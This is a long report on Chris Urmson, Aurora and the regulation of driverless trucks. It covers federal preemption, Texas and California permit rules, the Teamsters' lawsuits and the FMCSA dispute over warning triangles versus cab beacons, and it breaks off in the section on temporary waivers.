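# Chris Urmson on autonomous vehicle regulation and federal policy

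## Who regulates self-driving vehicles, and what Urmson asked for from 2017 to 2021

Chris Urmson is a roboticist and the chief executive of Aurora, an American company that runs driverless freight trucks. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was director of technology for the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by a US military research agency. From 2009 he led the technical side of Google's self-driving car project. He left Google in 2016 and founded Aurora in 2017 with Sterling Anderson, formerly of Tesla, and Drew Bagnell, formerly of Uber. Since then Urmson and Aurora have made many requests of lawmakers and regulators, some sweeping and some very small. They have repeatedly asked for the federal government to set the safety rules for self-driving vehicles, instead of each state writing its own. How much that would change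 depends on how regulatory powers are already divided.

### The division of powers

In the United States, the federal and state governments regulate different aspects of motor vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which govern the design and performance of new vehicles, including their brakes, lights, mirrors, tires and airbags. States handle licensing and registration, traffic law and its enforcement, insurance and liability, as NHTSA (2017) repeated in written testimony on self-driving cars. Trucks are also subject to the rules of a second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, their drivers and how they operate their trucks. One FMCSA rule specifies where a driver must place warning triangles around a stopped truck. A federal standard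 overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption.

This arrangement assumes that the vehicle and the driver are separate. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving while active, is part of the vehicle and also its driver. A state that examines the competence of an ADS is therefore examining equipment, which is NHTSA's responsibility. In *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, a report for members of Congress, Canis (2021) put this merging of roles first among the disagreements that had kept Congress from passing a law. Congress still had not passed one by July 2026, when Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) described a "free-for-all" among federal, state and city governments.

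In the United States, as NHTSA has explained, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need federal safety approval before selling them. Many other countries use "type approval", in which a government body examines a model first. A US manufacturer declares, after taking reasonable care, that the vehicle would pass if NHTSA tested it against every applicable standard. NHTSA runs its own compliance tests, but manufacturers need not follow the same procedures. Under the FMVSS, a company certifies equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well an ADS drives, because the standards do not cover it. NHTSA confirmed this in a 2019 Federal Register notice, *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, and was still developing its first standards for ADS driving in 2026.

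Urmson first asked Congress to change this system while he was at Google. His *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google* (2016), given to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, proposed giving the Secretary of Transportation a new power to approve safety innovations that met or exceeded the level of safety in existing standards. He also warned of a "growing patchwork": in two years 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars, and the five states that had passed laws had no common definitions or licensing structures. Six weeks later, at a NHTSA forum at Stanford, he said that "vehicle safety standards are not the expertise of the states," The Detroit Bureau reported. He wanted NHTSA to be the expert authority for the whole country. Researchers and consumer advocates at the same forum told the agency that the cars would not be ready for the road any time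 soon, according to Roads & Bridges' *Self-driving car advocates say feds should set rules* (2016).

Urmson made two complaints, one about inconsistent rules and one about expertise, and they call for different remedies. Any uniform rule, strict or lax, would fix the inconsistency. NHTSA's expertise helps the public only if the agency uses it to write a standard for automated driving, and the agency had no such standard.

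### The bills of 2017 and 2018

In Aurora's first year, Congress came close to settling who would regulate self-driving vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, and a month later the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version, the AV START Act. Both bills would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. They would also have allowed far more vehicles on the road under exemptions, which are permissions, given after public comment, to depart from a federal rule. The law capped FMVSS exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year. The House bill would have raised that cap in steps to 100,000, and the Senate bill to 80,000. Companies would have had to report to NHTSA on how they had addressed safety, but Canis noted that neither bill required the agency to set up a way of assessing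 the reports.

The Senate bill never reached a floor vote. Five Democratic senators (Feinstein, Gillibrand, Blumenthal, Markey and Udall) set out their objections on preemption, exemptions and cybersecurity in a letter of March 14, 2018. Four days later, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Opposition predated the crash, as Feinstein had declared herself "strongly opposed" the previous December, but Reason reported that the crash made cautious senators more cautious. The trial lawyers' association also objected, partly because it worried that crash victims would be forced into arbitration. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the association welcomed a revision that protected claims under state law but opposed the redrafted bill after reading the full text.

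That December a committee staff draft included concessions, including clearer state authority over traffic law, limits on arbitration, and a yearly review of exemptions, but they came too late to save the bill. Senator John Thune, its lead sponsor, said, "You can put a nail in that coffin" (Dodge, 2018, *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*).

Carmakers supported the bills by arguing that some 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and that deaths would start to fall sooner if fully autonomous vehicles spread sooner. But opponents seem to have had the stronger argument on preemption. The Senate bill's special bar on state rules would have lasted until NHTSA wrote standards for these vehicles, and until then neither the states nor the federal government would have set any requirement for how well they drove. In Consumer Reports' *Joint statement on failure of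 controversial driverless car bill*, safety and consumer groups called for binding minimum standards, including a "vision test" for self-driving vehicles.

Urmson spoke in public at least twice while the Senate bill was stuck, and he did not mention the bill either time, according to the published accounts. In January 2018, a reporter asked him what was standing in the way of self-driving cars. He named getting the technology to handle rare events and manufacturing at scale, but not regulation (Krisher, 2018, *Five questions for autonomous car pioneer Chris Urmson*). In April, three weeks after the Tempe crash, he shared a stage in Pittsburgh with Pennsylvania's transportation secretary. *Aurora CEO Chris Urmson says self-driving tech too important not to succeed* (Aupperlee, 2018) reports that he asked for regulation not to be "overly prescriptive on how you solve the problem", since the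 technology was young and strict rules could lead it into a dead end. He had not studied the state's new voluntary testing guidelines in detail, but said they looked "good in spirit" and added, "We do worry about the perfect being the enemy of the good."

### The 2019 letter to Congress

His views on federal law are much clearer from the following year, when the House and Senate committees tried again and asked companies for comments. Urmson signed Aurora's reply, which the company published in September as *A letter to Congress* (2019). He mainly wanted NHTSA to keep its "primary safety authority" in relation to the states, and every company to be able to use exemptions from the FMVSS.

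Urmson supported the same division of authority as the 2017 bills. He wanted the federal government to regulate the vehicles' design, construction and performance, and each state to keep deciding how companies could test and deploy them on its roads. Traffic law, he said, was "clearly within state jurisdiction". He warned that if states began to regulate design, the result would be an "unnavigable patchwork" and the United States would lose its lead in the technology.

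That warning was about the future. The differences he reported at the time, in how easily a company could deploy from one state to the next, came from the power he was content to leave with the states, which Texas and California went on to use quite differently. His warning had some basis, though, because a New Jersey bill would in effect set a state design standard. The bill, which Axios reported on in July 2026, would require self-driving vehicles to carry cameras and at least two additional sensors, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis.

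Urmson's example of conflicting law was the right turn. Some places require a driver turning right to use the bike lane, and others forbid it. He took no position on which was safer and asked only that Congress give guidance toward uniformity. Charity Allen (2019), Aurora's head of regulatory counsel, had written in late August in *Conflicting road rules across cities could be a challenge for AVs* that a company testing in a handful of places can program each town's rules individually, but that the task becomes much harder across fifty states and thousands of cities. The right turn is a fair example of a real nuisance, but it doesn't support the request about NHTSA. The two rules would still conflict even if the agency had complete and exclusive authority over vehicle design, because both are traffic law.

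Urmson supported raising the number of vehicles allowed under each exemption and lifting the two-year limit, arguing that the low limit on vehicle numbers discouraged investment in new kinds of vehicle. He did not propose a new number. His support was conditional on a "level playing field", so that companies like Aurora would not be at a disadvantage against incumbents. He was presumably concerned because the law counts exempt vehicles by manufacturer, and Aurora was building a driving system for other companies' vehicles.

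The numerical limit has not changed since, and only Congress can raise it. Nuro, a maker of small delivery robots, received the first exemption for an autonomous vehicle in February 2020, for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger vehicle in July 2026, for 2,500 vehicles a year from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). The procedure, however, has changed. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced updated guidance for applicants and a rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before the grant. The agency is also rewriting the standards on gear shifting, windshield wiping, braking and other matters, and expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished. In his letter, Urmson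 had backed modernizing the standards and expressed concern about incumbents. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raised a similar concern about Zoox, arguing that being first could let the company shape the rules for everyone else.

A truck that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no such exemption. Urmson was right that the FMVSS were not written with self-driving technology in mind, but NHTSA had said in its Federal Register notice, four months before his letter, that the standards do not forbid an ADS. It added that they pose no certification problem for a vehicle with manual controls and conventional seating, provided it otherwise meets them. Problems arise when a manufacturer leaves out the controls, as Zoox does, or when someone disables required equipment. Aurora later acknowledged this in *Maintaining our lead* (2023), writing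 that "today's federal regulations allow for driverless operations". The exemption request therefore mattered for purpose-built robotaxis and delivery pods, but hardly at all for conventional freight trucks. The federal rule that did hinder Aurora's trucks was FMCSA's rule on warning triangles.

Aurora sent nearly the same requests to a House subcommittee in February 2020, this time signed by Gerardo Interiano, its head of government relations. Interiano also asked Congress to legislate from a "technology neutral standpoint", and he argued more forcefully than Urmson had for acting quickly. Aurora (2020) told the subcommittee that "thousands of people die" every day of delay. That is true only worldwide, where 1.25 million road deaths a year come to about 3,400 a day. The US had 36,096 road deaths in 2019, or about 99 a day, and no one had shown what share of them the technology would prevent.

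### The 2021 letter to NHTSA

In December 2020 NHTSA turned to the gap in its standards with *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which asked for comments on how to judge the ADS itself. It proposed to look at four functions: how the system takes in information through its sensors, detects other road users, plans a route, and carries out the plan. Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer and a former Department of Transportation official, summarized the company's answer in April 2021, so the wording here is his, not Urmson's.

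In *A letter to regulators*, Beuse (2021) asked for technology-neutral, performance-based rules. NHTSA would test what the whole vehicle can do and leave the choice of sensors and software to the developer. This proposal applies the idea behind Urmson's plea in Pittsburgh against prescriptive rules. Beuse also asked for a shared roadmap of the safety work under way in government and industry, and for a national effort to standardize road rules. Because regulations can take years, he wanted NHTSA in the meantime to strengthen the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, a public document in which a company describes how it builds safety into its vehicles. He did not say whether that would mean making it compulsory.

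The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates serious accidents, had already criticized the self-assessment system after examining the Tempe crash. It found that Uber's vehicle detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its investigators blamed the inattentive operator and an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. They also faulted NHTSA, which did not require companies to file self-assessments and had no process for evaluating the ones it received. Companies chose whether to report and what to include, and they assessed their own safety. By April 2021, Canis counted 27 companies that had filed a self-assessment, while 63 held permits to test in California alone. Beuse had helped rebuild the safety program at Uber's self-driving unit after the crash, and Aurora bought that unit in January 2021.

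Aurora's answer to the problem was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine use the same method. Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021. The framework breaks a broad claim into layers of narrower ones, and the company needs evidence for each before treating it as settled. Beuse compared it to learning the height of a mountain and the number of steps to the top before setting out. He thought the public could learn more from it than from the usual proxies, such as miles driven or how often a test driver had to take over, as he explained in Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars*.

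A safety case is an improvement on a brochure because a critic can point to the particular claim that lacks support. But the company still writes the claims, gathers the evidence and decides when there is enough of it. Beuse had committed to share Aurora's framework with NHTSA and the public, but the framework only sets out what Aurora would have to prove. In *Manufacturer self-certification of AVs?*, a writer for the trucking publication CCJ asked of self-certification in general, "who outside those companies will know if they really do meet requirements?" The question applies to a safety case as much as to brakes, and in his summary Beuse did not propose that NHTSA, or anyone else outside the company, should have the power to reject a safety case.

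## State rules in Texas, California and elsewhere

Texas and California disagree about whether the state should examine a self-driving truck before it carries freight with nobody aboard. Texas accepts the company's written assurance that the truck complies with the law. Since April 2026, California has required a safety case and can reject it, a power Beuse had not proposed giving to anyone. Aurora launched its driverless service in Texas while California kept the company's trucks out.

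### Texas: permission without inspection

The Texas legislature passed its first law on driverless vehicles in May 2017, with one vote against it in the two chambers combined. Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles* allowed a vehicle to drive itself "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present". The vehicle had to meet five conditions:

- It could obey traffic law.
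- It had a recording device.
- Its ADS complied with federal law and safety standards.
- It had a Texas title and registration.
- It carried as much insurance as the state required of any other vehicle.

The law treated the automated driving system as a licensed driver and made its owner responsible for traffic violations. It also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own operating rules.

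General Motors and Waymo, the company that grew out of Urmson's project at Google, testified for the bill. House Research Organization's *SB 2205 bill analysis* (2017) does not list Aurora, then a few months old, as a witness. Some opponents wanted no law, so that the market could regulate itself. Others wanted higher insurance limits, in case a small firm retrofitted cars with the technology and could not pay for the damage they caused.

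Aurora later described the law as all it needed. In March 2023 an Aurora employee with a background in government wrote in Aurora's *Paving the way* (2023) that existing law would let the company operate without a driver in Texas once it was ready, and that the launch did not depend on new federal legislation. That November Aurora put it more bluntly in a post signed by "the Aurora Team": "no restrictions prevent us from launching our driverless product in Texas today." (The same post asked FMCSA to let trucks use warning beacons instead of triangles.)

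The launch came almost eighteen months later. In the meantime, Aurora tried to win over officials who had little formal power to stop it. Interiano wrote in Aurora's *Trust and transparency* (2025) that staff had met or communicated with more than 500 government leaders in a year, and that one employee had testified before the Texas legislature. Aurora had also run more than 800 road tests with police in Frisco, near Dallas, to prepare for encounters with emergency vehicles. Interiano wanted officials and communities to have "a vested interest in our success".

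At the end of April 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving. It had first closed its safety case, meaning it judged its own evidence complete, and Texas did not require anyone else to agree. Aurora then put a person back in the front seat as an observer. Urmson said Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for this because of its own processes and its concern about prototype parts, Trucking Dive reported. Aurora maintained that the truck could drive without the observer's help. That July, Urmson reported more than 20,000 "driverless miles" by the end of June in Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and did not mention the observer. A year later, he announced a new fleet of trucks from a different manufacturer, International, that ran "without a person behind the wheel" (Aurora (2026), in its second-quarter earnings call).

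Texas's rules did not hold Aurora back. The state had allowed empty cabs for more than seven years before Aurora was ready to use one, and a business partner demanded the observer. Aurora still needed a permissive law to launch, but that law left private companies to make the hard decisions about when the system was good enough and whose parts to trust.

### What Texas added in 2025

In May 2025 the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, backed Texas House Bill 4402, which would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles. In a press release, the union accused Aurora of endangering motorists (Teamsters, 2025). Brent Taylor, who leads the union's joint council in Dallas, spoke of billionaires stealing the jobs of "hundreds of thousands of Texans who turn a key for a living," as quoted in The Trucker's *Teamsters call on Texas lawmakers to support driverless vehicle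 bill*.

The bill cleared a House committee, but the law the Texas Legislature passed that year, *S.B. No. 2807*, confirmed that no human driver need be aboard, though it also gave state agencies a role that the 2017 law had denied them. A company that carries goods or passengers commercially without a driver must now hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. To get one, the company must state in writing that its vehicles meet the earlier conditions and a new requirement that they can bring themselves to a safe stop if the ADS fails. It must also give the state police agency a plan that tells firefighters, police and ambulance crews how to reach a support specialist, move the vehicle and tell whether the ADS is on. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

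Texas's authorization process is closer to registration than to a driving test, because the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve any complete application. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists no fee and no expiry date. The department can suspend or restrict a company's authorization if its vehicle has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but it must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the company appeals and the state doesn't hold a hearing within the 60-day legal deadline, the authorization is automatically restored.

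The law took effect on September 1, 2025, and the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, after the agencies wrote their rules. Less than three months later, the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) advised a state senate committee that the program was too new to evaluate, which seems right.

In his July 2025 letter, Urmson called the regulatory backdrop "already supportive" and praised a federal bill at some length, but he did not mention the Texas law. Aurora did help explain that law. PlusAI's event listing *Autonomous Trucking & Texas SB 2807* (2025) lists Jeremiah Kuntz of Aurora as a workshop speaker alongside the senator who wrote the law. A Jeremiah Kuntz had registered as a neutral witness on the 2017 bill, on behalf of the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles.

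### California: from a ban to a permit system

California licensed robotaxis but barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which ruled out even testing a freight truck with a safety driver. It was the only state with such a ban, partly because of union objections about jobs, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. Lawmakers twice passed bills to require a human operator, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, as CCJ's *Texas proposes driverless truck ban as Uber Freight, Hirschbach partnership takes off* noted. The ban remained, but the vetoes left the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) free to lift it.

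The department did so on April 28, 2026. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. A heavy truck needs 500,000 miles of testing at each of the two test stages. Of that million miles, 200,000 must be in California, according to a law firm's analysis, Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). For comparison, Aurora's trucks covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles between the 2025 launch and the end of June 2026.

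Besides meeting the mileage requirement, which is simpler, the company must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates the case on its merits and may consult outside experts. Before it allows commercial operation, the department must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Covington also noted that seven kinds of change, even to the days of the week a vehicle runs, require a modified permit, with further mileage and paperwork. A developer that updates its system often could spend a lot of time waiting for modified permits.

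Companies must then keep reporting data to the DMV. Depending on the permit, this includes miles traveled, collisions, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Heavy trucks must also stop at highway patrol weigh stations. This is a practical obstacle for Aurora. Urmson told investors in July 2026 that the company had only recently begun supervised tests of driving through weigh stations.

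In August the California DMV issued its first heavy-truck permits, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and that the trucks may not test on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations. Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks around Mountain View.

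### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On August 5, days before the permits, Teamsters California (2026) announced that it was suing the DMV. In a petition filed in Alameda County, the union asks the court to declare that the state adopted the rules in error and to stop the DMV from enforcing them. According to Popa, the union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. The union would not have to prove that the trucks are unsafe to win on either argument. If it wins on the first, the state could presumably do the study and adopt similar rules again. The case was still pending in mid-August 2026 and had not stopped the DMV from issuing permits.

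The union calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs. Press accounts differ on the number. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives about 400,000, while the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000. The union says the law required an official economic study. Such a study might have supplied a better figure.

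Mufaddal Ezzy, a senior director of government relations at Aurora, made the company's case to California rather than Urmson. *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), a set of slides for the state's transportation commission in May 2026, presented the technology as a remedy for a shortage of drivers. Ezzy wrote that the industry would need 1.2 million more drivers over ten years and that large fleets had annual turnover above 90%. The 1.2 million figure comes from the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies. The turnover figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because a driver who leaves one fleet for another adds to turnover without reducing the number of drivers.

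Ezzy also wrote that 82% of workers in the autonomous vehicle industry earn more than the median US wage, and that many of these jobs do not require a college degree. That is a fair point about the quality of the new jobs, but it does not show how many there will be or whether truck drivers will get them. In his 2025 shareholder letter, Urmson wrote that carriers could "supplement their traditional drivers", and he listed labor costs of about $1 a mile among the problems that Aurora's system addresses. Carriers might well keep their drivers while freight grows, but they save that labor cost only on trucks without a driver, so the union has reason to worry.

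In Texas, the Teamsters argue that having a human operator is "common sense" for safety. Ezzy responds first by citing the record of human drivers, noting that 5,900 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2022. A study that Aurora commissioned from the consulting firm Steer Group estimated that self-driving technology could prevent nearly 500 deaths a year by 2035, TribLive reported. Urmson told investors that the system had caused no collisions in its 440,000 driverless miles. This is encouraging, but it relies on Aurora's own judgment of what caused any collisions, and fatal truck crashes are so rare per mile that even a fairly dangerous system could drive that distance without one. California's million miles would also be too few to settle the question, which is a reason to examine the safety case as well.

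### Pennsylvania and the Sun Belt

Pennsylvania, where Aurora has its headquarters, is another state where legal permission has not been enough to put driverless trucks on the road. In 2022 the state lifted its restriction on driverless vehicles, a change Aurora called "landmark legislation" in a March 2023 post. Certified companies may now operate trucks there with nobody aboard, but none was doing so in spring 2026, according to TribLive, and Interiano could not give a date for Aurora's first driverless truck in the state.

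By May 2026 Aurora was hauling freight autonomously in three Sun Belt states, and its route from Fort Worth to Phoenix crosses New Mexico. TribLive attributed this concentration partly to the region's light regulation and partly to mild weather and strong demand. Interiano blamed uneven laws and said that interstate trucking could not work with a "patchwork", the word Urmson had used to Congress. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, also sees value in national rules, but he blames the industry for the differences between states. He said that its trade association seeks the most permissive law it can get in each state instead of a consistent one, and that companies unhappy with the patchwork "should look in the mirror". The association disputed this and said that it supports state and federal policies that encourage safe deployment.

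### One truck, two states

If an Aurora truck left Fort Worth with an empty cab and continued west from Phoenix on Interstate 10 toward Los Angeles, the permit Aurora received in August 2026 would require it to take on a safety driver before entering California.

Much of the law would stay the same. NHTSA's vehicle standards and its requirements to report crashes and defects apply on both sides of the state line, as do FMCSA's rules for trucking companies, including the one on warning devices. Traffic law would change, as it does for any truck. The table compares the other state requirements at the start and end of the trip.

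| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Not required | Safety driver, until Aurora qualifies for a driverless permit |
| State permission | One authorization, with no expiry date | A separate permit for each stage |
| Proof of safety | The company's written statement | Test mileage and a safety case that the DMV evaluates |
| Traffic violations | Citation to the authorization holder | Notice to the company, which has 72 hours to respond |
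| Reports to the state | Changes to the application documents, within 30 days | Regular data on driving, failures and collisions |
| Emergencies | Response plan and an available support specialist | Response plan, updated yearly, and calls answered within 30 seconds |
| Local powers | Cities may not regulate operation | Emergency officials may order vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes |

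Most of these differences concern permission to operate and state supervision. A few of California's requirements also cover equipment. The truck needs a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the ADS is engaged. Covington warned that federal law might preempt such requirements because NHTSA regulates vehicle equipment.

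## The dispute with FMCSA over warning triangles

The rule on warning devices is the same in every state, but a truck with an empty cab has nobody to carry it out. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything but ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices. Three reflective triangles or six fusees (a kind of flare) are enough. Overdrive's *FMCSA sued over warning-device exemption denial* describes the normal placement as one device beside the truck, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. On a divided highway such as an interstate, all three go on the side of approaching traffic, with the farthest 200 feet back. If a curve or the crest of a hill would hide the truck, the driver must place a device up to 500 feet away in that direction.

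An automated driving system (ADS) can turn on a truck's flashers, but it can't get out and place warning triangles. Labor unions could not stop Aurora in Texas, and Newsom had vetoed their bills in California, so they took up the triangle rule in Washington, according to Understanding AI's *Driverless trucks are coming and unions aren’t happy about it*.

### The 2023 request and its two studies

Aurora applied for an exemption in January 2023, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Fights FMCSA Ruling on Hazard Warnings*. Its co-applicant was Waymo, which was also developing driverless trucks. The two companies wanted permission for themselves and "similarly situated companies" to use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead of warning triangles for five years. FMCSA can grant such an exemption only if it finds that safety would likely be at least as high as under the rule.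 To show this, the companies submitted two studies from 2022, which FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes in some detail.

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to run an experiment on a closed track. Forty-eight people, half by day and half by night, drove toward a truck stopped in their lane, beside the road or just past a curve. The researchers compared how well drivers noticed, recognized and responded to the truck when it had beacons and when it had triangles. They concluded that participants preferred the beacons.

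Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors on the truck to track more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. Aurora reported that similar proportions of drivers responded to the beacons and to the triangles, at similar distances, and that similar proportions gave the truck more room.

Of the 51 public comments FMCSA received, 25 were broadly in favor, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. Truck makers, freight companies and the National Fraternal Order of Police supported the request. The critics included transport unions, a towing association, road safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own trucks.

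### Why FMCSA refused

FMCSA rejected the companies' application in December 2024, partly because it thought they had barely defined the device. They proposed lights between the top of the side mirrors and the top of the cab, and asked the agency to permit "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The studies had tested particular lights in particular positions, so the results did not cover everything the companies wanted permission to use. The agency also did not want to exempt unnamed companies with fleets of unknown size when the application offered no adequate way to monitor them.

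The agency then examined the results closely. Aurora had tested its beacons for eight minutes in each of eight scenarios (four road layouts, by day and by night), about 64 minutes in all. Beacons drew 2.75% more responses than triangles overall, but did worse in five of the eight scenarios. On Waymo's track, nine of 12 daytime drivers noticed the truck after the curve when it had beacons, while all 12 did when it had triangles. Of the participants who answered a question about which device was better for signaling a stopped truck, eight out of ten chose triangles.

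Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. FMCSA called the differences between Aurora's scenarios small. In Waymo's study, all three misses on the curve involved beacons, but if the two devices were equally easy to notice, that would happen by chance about one time in nine. The study was too small to show whether beacons do worse on curves. This uncertainty still counted against the applicants, because the law required them to show that beacons would likely be as safe and did not require FMCSA to show that they were worse.

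More seriously, neither study included a baseline of a stopped truck with no warning device. A tractor-trailer is large, and if drivers were reacting to the truck itself, beacons and triangles would score about the same even if neither did any good. FMCSA concluded that the companies had not shown what the beacons contributed. The missing baseline also leaves the value of the triangles unproven, as Aurora soon argued.

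FMCSA also wanted evidence on bad weather, on trailers of different heights and on trucks lying on their sides. It pointed out that people, not an ADS, had apparently switched on the beacons in both studies.

The companies had already answered some of the critics in a two-and-a-half-page response in April 2023. They said they had tested beacons on or after curves and beyond the crest of a hill, that separate power supplies could protect the lights from an electrical fault, and that beacons would come on immediately while triangles could take ten minutes. FMCSA replied that the companies had sent no further evidence for these claims. The point about timing is still a good one, because a conventional truck has only its hazard flashers to warn traffic until the driver has set out the triangles.

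### Where the warning starts

A triangle stands behind the truck, while a cab beacon is at the front. If the beacon is 55 feet ahead of the trailer's rear doors, which is about right for a standard 53-foot trailer, a triangle 100 feet behind the doors is 155 feet closer to an approaching driver than the beacon is. At 65 miles per hour, or about 95 feet per second, the driver reaches the triangle 1.6 seconds before passing the beacon. On an interstate, where the farthest triangle must be 200 feet back, the difference grows to 255 feet, or 2.7 seconds.

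This means, as FMCSA noted, that a beacon must be visible from farther away than a triangle to give the same notice, not that drivers see beacons 2.7 seconds later. On a straight road at night, a bright flashing light may well be visible from far enough away. Extra brightness helps much less around a sharp bend or over a crest, where the road's shape can hide the cab, but a person can walk back and put a triangle where traffic will see it. FMCSA suspected that the studies had not tested such places, because one of Aurora's curves appeared to have a 75 mph speed limit, which is too high for a sharp bend.

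### The lawsuit

On January 10, 2025, Aurora asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the denial. Its petition said FMCSA had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously", according to *Aurora files suit against USDOT over rejection of cab-mounted warning beacons* (Guthrie, 2025). US courts review most federal agency decisions under this standard, asking whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, not whether the judges would have made the same choice. Aurora complained that FMCSA had spent nearly two years on the application without asking a clarifying question and had then failed to explain why two favorable studies were not enough.

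Aurora also accused the agency of a double standard. FMCSA had admitted that it had "never conducted experimental research" on the effect of warning devices, and Aurora argued that its own data far exceeded any data supporting the existing rule, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking’s triangle-shaped problem goes to court*. The admission came from a notice FMCSA had published two days before the suit. The agency planned to put 256 drivers on a closed course to test whether, and how much, warning devices affect how people drive around a stopped truck. It described earlier research as generally inconclusive or inconsistent.

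Ossa Fisher, Aurora's president, made the public case for beacons in the company's *Standing Up for Safety*. According to Guthrie, Fisher argued that emergency and construction vehicles already use flashing lights, that nobody had updated the triangle system since 1972, and that "countless truck drivers" had died while placing triangles. The danger to drivers is a reason to let conventional trucks use beacons, but it did little to support the application that FMCSA had rejected, which covered trucks with nobody aboard and trucks whose drivers were there only to test the beacons.

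Aurora probably had the weaker legal argument. FMCSA had given detailed reasons, with page references to both studies, so it is hard to argue that the agency ignored the evidence. But Aurora was right that the standard was odd. Aurora had to show that beacons were as safe as the existing rule, and nobody had measured how much safety that rule provided. The companies could have partly solved this problem by testing a truck with no warning device.

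The court never ruled on the argument. In October 2025 Aurora obtained a waiver, a short-term permission to depart from the rule, and announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it would file to dismiss the case.

### Driving without permission to use beacons

Aurora launched its driverless service between the denial and the waiver, while the triangle rule still applied. Fisher had said in January that the denial "does not prevent us from complying with existing regulations". It was less clear how Aurora would comply, and FMCSA referred questions about that to the company, according to Land Line, OOIDA's magazine. Urmson rode in the back of the truck on the first run, so he could have set out triangles on that trip. The observer who later sat in the front seat could also have done so, although Urmson said the observer was there because of Paccar's concerns.

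Urmson largely left the argument over triangles to Fisher and the company's lawyers. In his post about the launch, which Land Line quoted, he emphasized that the truck had no police escort and that Aurora had not closed the road. The closest link between him and the request is a 2023 post in which Aurora, rather than Urmson himself, gave the beacons as an example of the "common-sense policy updates" he had recommended to Congress.

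Aurora could presumably have kept an employee in each truck, or sent one out from a nearby depot within ten minutes. Either would have been expensive for a large fleet, and the first would have defeated the purpose of a driverless truck. Aurora could therefore still launch with a few trucks on one route, but the rule would have made expansion much harder.

### Three months at a time

The first waiver ran from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026. FMCSA can issue a waiver without asking for public comment, and CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025) noted that the agency had not yet published this one in the Federal Register. Any other company with Level 4 trucks, which drive themselves on defined roads and in defined conditions, could use the waiver after certifying that it had suitable beacons and would follow the terms, as Kodiak later did.

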